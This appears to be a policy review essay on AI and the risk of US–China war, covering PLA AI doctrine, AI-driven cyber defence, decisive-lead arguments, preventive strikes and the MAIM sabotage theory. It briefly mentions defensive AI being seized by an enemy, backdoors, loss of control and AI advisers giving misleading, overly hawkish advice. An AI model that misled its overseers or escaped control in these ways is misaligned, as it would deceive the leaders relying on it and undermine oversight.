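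*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 to find out what the PLA wants from AI. Two authors from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, describe a system that resembles a ride-hailing app. It issues a live list of targets, and software assigns each one to the most suitable weapon. Other researchers are developing swarms whose drones divide the work among themselves. Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that one operator could control more than 200 drones in tests of such swarms. Swarms may appeal to the Party because they allow quick local decisions without giving any local officer more authority.

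PLA authors do not expect AI to give headquarters a perfect view of the battlefield. Some predict that it will "change the nature of the fog of war", because an enemy could feed it false signals, maps and videos. Others warn of "information cocoons", in which officers see only what the software selects for them. According to *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), PLA researchers do have an AI "command brain" as a distant goal, but they lack trustworthy data and skilled people.

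Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI in logistics, but only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions. The PLA could be keeping combat applications secret, so the articles they reviewed are better evidence of what it wants than of what it can do. Using AI to centralise command further would make attacks on the PLA's headquarters and communications more effective. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues warn that full adoption of mission command would make such attacks less effective.

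### Could better code favour cyber defenders?

Headquarters and drones both run on software, and a flaw in it can let an enemy in. Cyber attackers now have a structural advantage because they need only one usable flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect everything. Burdette and co-authors argue that AI could eventually reverse this by writing better code and fixing flaws before anyone installs it. They give the example of flaws falling from 3 per 10,000 lines to 3 per 100,000.

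In a system of 10 million lines, that would reduce the number of flaws from 3,000 to 300. An attacker needs only one flaw but has to find it, and having fewer flaws makes that less likely. If there are n flaws and the attacker has a probability p of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives examples.

| Flaws in the system | Chance of finding each flaw | Chance of finding at least one |
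|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 30 | 1% | 26% |

A tenfold improvement in the code helps defenders a great deal if attackers' abilities stay the same. But if AI also makes attackers ten times better at finding each flaw, that cancels the gain. In this illustration, defenders therefore benefit only if AI removes flaws faster than it improves attackers' ability to find the remaining ones.

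There are good reasons to think AI could help cyber defenders. They have the original source code, which attackers often lack, and they can search it before release. If both sides use similar models, defenders will already have removed the flaws that an attacker's model would find most easily. A single repair can also protect every copy of a program. An attacker with a better model would still find flaws that defenders had missed, so defenders would have to search their code again whenever models improved.

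Tests show that AI can both find and repair software flaws. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, the finalists' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures understate what AI can now do. But the systems repaired fewer flaws than they found, and attackers can still get in through the unrepaired ones. The contest also did not measure how many new flaws AI introduces when it writes code, so its results can't confirm a tenfold fall.

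### The transition and the danger to defensive AI

In the short term, AI probably helps attackers more. They can use it to search the software that armed forces already run, while defenders benefit from cleaner code only as new software replaces the old. If a military rewrote half of the 10-million-line system to the higher standard, 1,650 flaws would remain, 1,500 of them in the old half. Warships and aircraft stay in service for decades, and their operators can't install a fix until they have checked that it won't disable a radar or a weapon. A model as skilled as Mitre's million programmers would be most dangerous while the old software is still in use, though a disabling first strike would require far more than finding flaws.

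AI can repair old code as well as write new code, so the length of the transition depends partly on how quickly militaries approve repairs. Letting AI install repairs automatically would be faster, but the AI would need access to most of the network to watch for intruders, and permission to change the software to repair it. An enemy who took control of the AI would gain both, which ScienceBlog compares to handing over the keys to the entire network.

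Defenders can limit the damage by giving each AI system access to only part of the network and having a separate system or person approve its changes, though both measures slow the defence. Using several different models would also help, because a flaw in one might not exist in the others. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry found no matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

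The PLA has the same problem. *China's AI Arsenal* reports that the PLA is developing AI to detect intrusions into its networks, and Wang and colleagues found that PLA researchers worry about backdoors in AI systems. Two professors at the PLA's Army Engineering University also fear attacks on the computing centres and power plants that military AI depends on. An enemy could shut down a defensive AI by cutting its power, without finding a flaw in its code.

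## When would an AI lead be decisive, and would it tempt either side to attack first?

In their *Bulletin* essay, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak set three conditions for a lead in AI to cause a war of aggression. The lead must be decisive, rivals must fail to catch up in time, and the leader must have aims it can achieve only by force.

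People who write about an AI race often forget the condition about aims. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, and it wanted nothing from Moscow that seemed worth another world war. China's claim to Taiwan is different, since Beijing has never ruled out taking the island by force. A Chinese lead would therefore come closer to meeting this condition than an American one, though Chinese leaders would dispute that.

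### Could AI overcome nuclear retaliation?

A lead that wins battles may still not be decisive against a nuclear power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) name two conditions under which artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, could give its first developer a decisive advantage. Military capability must jump too quickly for rivals to match it or interfere, and the ASI must undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman assume that ASI would do both, to test the argument for racing on its own terms. Their paper is therefore useful for understanding what a decisive advantage requires, but it offers no evidence that AI will provide one.

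Overcoming nuclear retaliation is very hard. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons that can reach its attacker, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 300 is only about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰), and on average three get through. To have a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need about a 99.98 per cent chance of disabling each one.

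The cyber version of the wonder weapon is attractive in theory because an attack on the command system might avoid these odds by disabling every weapon at once. But a state can keep its nuclear command systems physically separate from other networks, as Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Delaney also considers using swarms of miniature drones to block missile launchers, and thinks such an attack could leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

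Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take a much more alarming view in their 2025 report *Superintelligence Strategy*. They suggest that a country that alone had superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". But unlike the United States and China, the Aztecs had no way to destroy their enemy's cities in return.

A country could also use an AI lead to gain dominance more slowly, without starting with a disarming strike. Once AI can do AI research, each system helps to build a better one, so a small lead could grow quickly. The leader could then hold back its rivals' AI projects while it built up an economic and industrial advantage, and eventually a military one. This is more plausible than dominance through a single perfect weapon, but it takes time, during which the rival still has its nuclear weapons and its own AI programme.

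### How long would a lead last?

Burdette and co-authors argue that adopting AGI quickly can matter more than inventing it first. Britain commissioned the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by 1941 Japan and the United States had stronger carrier forces. If the United States built AGI eight months before China but took 24 months to bring it into its forces, while China took 12, China would have AGI-equipped forces four months before the United States.

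Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes a similar view in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He argues that AGI adds to a state's power only if it can do specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and he expects that it will sometimes be unable to. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on the most capable models, and China as betting on wide adoption and the integration of AI into physical systems.

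The American lead in models is already short. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rates China as level with the "G7+" countries in AI models. Developers who lag can catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Many Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026), American executives hardly noticed these models before 2025, but companies such as Airbnb and Coinbase now use them. The article attributes their rise to theft as well as ordinary competition.

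Distillation works only if outsiders can query the stronger model, so a government could prevent it by keeping its best system secret. To catch up, a rival would then have to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or work out the same methods itself.

A copied model also needs chips to run on. Goujon and colleagues rate the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, although they put China ahead in energy. In written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. If one country can run a million copies of an AI programmer, a country with the same model but a quarter of the chips can run only 250,000. So if both countries have equally good models, that is good evidence that neither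 would monopolize AGI for long, but weaker evidence that neither could use far more of it than the other.

The significance of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. A six-month lead is modest at the present rate, but if automated research made progress ten times faster, it would equal five years of progress at today's rate. People often disagree about whether a lead would be decisive because they disagree about whether this acceleration will happen.

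### When would a state attack first?

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead might attack to prevent it. Burdette and Demelash say the pressure to attack depends on four variables, which Clark quotes: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well a preventive strategy would work, what its downsides would be, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes extreme demands the rival might make once it is stronger. The risk is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last.

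Suppose leaders see a 30 per cent chance that a rival's AGI will let the rival dominate them, and think that bombing its data centres would reduce this to 20 per cent. If they consider domination as bad as a general war, the attack makes sense only if it has less than a 10 per cent chance of starting one. Leaders who doubt that AGI is so powerful would put the initial risk below 30 per cent and have less to gain from attacking. The attack would also be less useful if the rival had spare data centres.

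Burdette and Demelash think leaders might attack first if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that they could use force to prevent this without starting a general war. It would be hard to hold both beliefs about the United States or China, because an attack large enough to stop a national AGI programme would be difficult to keep limited.

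In 1964 the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first bomb test. It decided against an attack despite its enormous military advantage and hostile relationship with Beijing. This is a strong reason to accept their judgement that war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. AGI could frighten leaders more than one additional nuclear power did, but China can now retaliate in a way it could not in 1964.

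Working from their three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash consider an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent one. The four variables may also explain why, and the table applies them to each case.

| Variable | Attack to prevent a rival's monopoly | Attack to preserve one's own monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Expected power shift | Leaders must rely on forecasts about a system that nobody has used | Leaders have seen what their own AGI can do |
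| Effectiveness | The attack must stop a leading programme that may be nearly finished | The attack must delay a programme that is behind |
| Cost | The rival may finish its AGI anyway and retaliate with its help | AGI may improve the attacker's defences, but the rival still has nuclear weapons |
| Inevitability of conflict | The rival may soon be strong enough to make extreme demands | The rival is weaker for now, so the danger is further away |

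An attack to prevent a monopoly looks more attractive only under the conditions in the last row. This implies that if the United States reaches AGI first, it will have the stronger temptation to attack, although American debate usually focuses on what a desperate China might do. But a state with a monopoly would have other options, such as export controls, and it might have to attack repeatedly as one country after another caught up.

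Burdette and Demelash base their conclusion on reasoning about scenarios, since no state has had AGI. They do not give a number for "low". A 1 per cent annual risk of war between the United States and China would be low by most standards, but it would add up to about 10 per cent over a decade.

### Why leaders' beliefs matter

Leaders would have to decide whether to attack before they had seen the rival's AGI at work. The RAND abstract *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says this uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong, but leaders might also avoid great risks while the size and timing of the danger are unclear.

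RAND explored these beliefs in a crisis exercise called Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. In each of six runs, a simulated National Security Advisor led a discussion of what to recommend to the US president. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American AI company had crossed a threshold it claimed was AGI and wanted direct government support.

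Participants who believed AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on that advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

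This supports the claim that beliefs about AGI affect what officials would do, but six discussions can't establish that the beliefs caused the choices. Someone who already distrusted China might have been more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend a tough response. Participants often advocated capital investment, looser energy regulation and giving AI companies access to government data, so a "more aggressive" response did not necessarily mean an attack. The exercise also can't show how officials in Beijing would react to the same news.

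The available evidence about Chinese beliefs is mildly reassuring. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. RAND's Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, cites reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Delaney points out that this scepticism could leave China unprepared if it proves wrong. A sudden change of mind might then be more dangerous than worry that had built up slowly.

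American rhetoric could cause such a change. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to American dominance after the Soviet collapse. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies have only a limited time to set the terms of the competition. A Chinese official who took these statements literally would believe that the shift will be decisive and that it will come soon, two of the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous.

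### Would states sabotage each other's AI projects?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence, without waiting to find out whether its lead would be decisive. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks that corrupt a model during training to missile strikes on data centres. *On the rationality of deterring ASI* argues that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every state, while one that keeps control threatens the survival of its peers, so the others have reason to interfere either way.

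Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and gives each a rough probability. The first is that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops ASI (70 per cent). The second is that China, if it expects this, will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent). The third is that the United States, if attacked in this way, will back down to avoid a world war (60 per cent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that the theory describes what will happen.

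The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). This looks much more pessimistic than Burdette and Demelash's finding, partly because Delaney includes covert cyberattacks and cut cables, which might delay a project for months without starting a war. Someone could expect frequent sabotage and still think war is unlikely.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated the proposal in an earlier RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr's later essay restates their objections. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. Intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would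 therefore watch the other with near-paranoia, and a misreading could start the war that the threats were meant to prevent.

Mazarr also thinks the Cold War analogy is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

Delaney notes that AI computing is currently very centralised, which weakens the objection about targets because a saboteur might need to hit only a few sites to cause a serious delay. Data centres are also hard to defend. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, though it was already at war with the United States. Delaney also thinks a state could overcome the lack of a clear threshold by starting with small attacks, from which its rival could learn where the limits are.

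Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would also closely track each other's progress, avoid falling far behind and make their societies harder to damage. His proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields. If progress is sudden, the promises will be hardest to keep when they matter most.

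Burdette and Demelash also favour resilience. If AGI depends on huge computing clusters, they recommend dispersed and hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that an attack on a few sites could not stop the work. This would make an attack less tempting, but supporters of MAIM think it would also remove the main restraint on a country that wants to race ahead. Delaney therefore says that those who want MAIM to work should put data centres in remote places and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, while those who prefer an American race to ASI should harden the data centres.

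Katzke and Futerman favour an agreement that each side can verify. They argue that ASI presents a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as it believes the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would do better by racing whatever the other did. In their view, racing is a mistake for both countries because it risks an attack and loss of control of the system. But their argument requires both governments to accept that ASI would be decisive, and a government that doubted this might see little reason to stop.

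### What CNAS proposed in August 2026

Stokes' report recommends that the US government run an exercise to test when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The report attracted attention because it discusses American attacks on China. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) presents it as a call to prepare for bombing Chinese data centres, but Stokes' recommendations are more cautious than that headline.

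Stokes considers sabotage by whichever state is behind, and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The French technology site Developpez.com quotes Stokes calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. Stokes and Burdette largely agree on this point.

However, Stokes wants to rehearse an American intervention to keep China from getting AGI first, a kind of attack that Burdette and Demelash find relatively less likely. An exercise could help officials learn before a crisis how poor their options are. But if Beijing found out about it, the exercise might also strengthen the belief there that conflict is inevitable, which is one of the four variables that make an attack more likely.

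### The other ways AI might cause a war

Shifts in power and preventive attacks are two of the six pathways in the *Bulletin* essay. RAND's summary lists the other four. AI could make aggression look more appealing by reducing the casualties and material losses of war. It could cause economic and social upheaval, and leaders might attack another country to divert attention from it. Military AI could start or escalate a crisis by accident, or after people lose control of it. AI systems could also give leaders wrong or overly hawkish advice.

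Burdette and co-authors consider distorted human judgement and shifts in power the most serious of the six, though they don't expect any of them to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, and nuclear weapons give them a strong reason to. Bad advice is dangerous because it misleads the people who are supposed to show this restraint. A president can still apologise or decline to retaliate after an autonomous drone fires by mistake, but may see no reason to wait if wrongly convinced that the other side is about to attack.

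Distorted judgement could also make the other pathways worse. An AI adviser might overestimate a rival's progress towards AGI, or wrongly predict that a limited strike would not escalate. Several advisers built on the same model might repeat the same error, and officials could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Leaders could then start a preventive war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage that it was nowhere near achieving.
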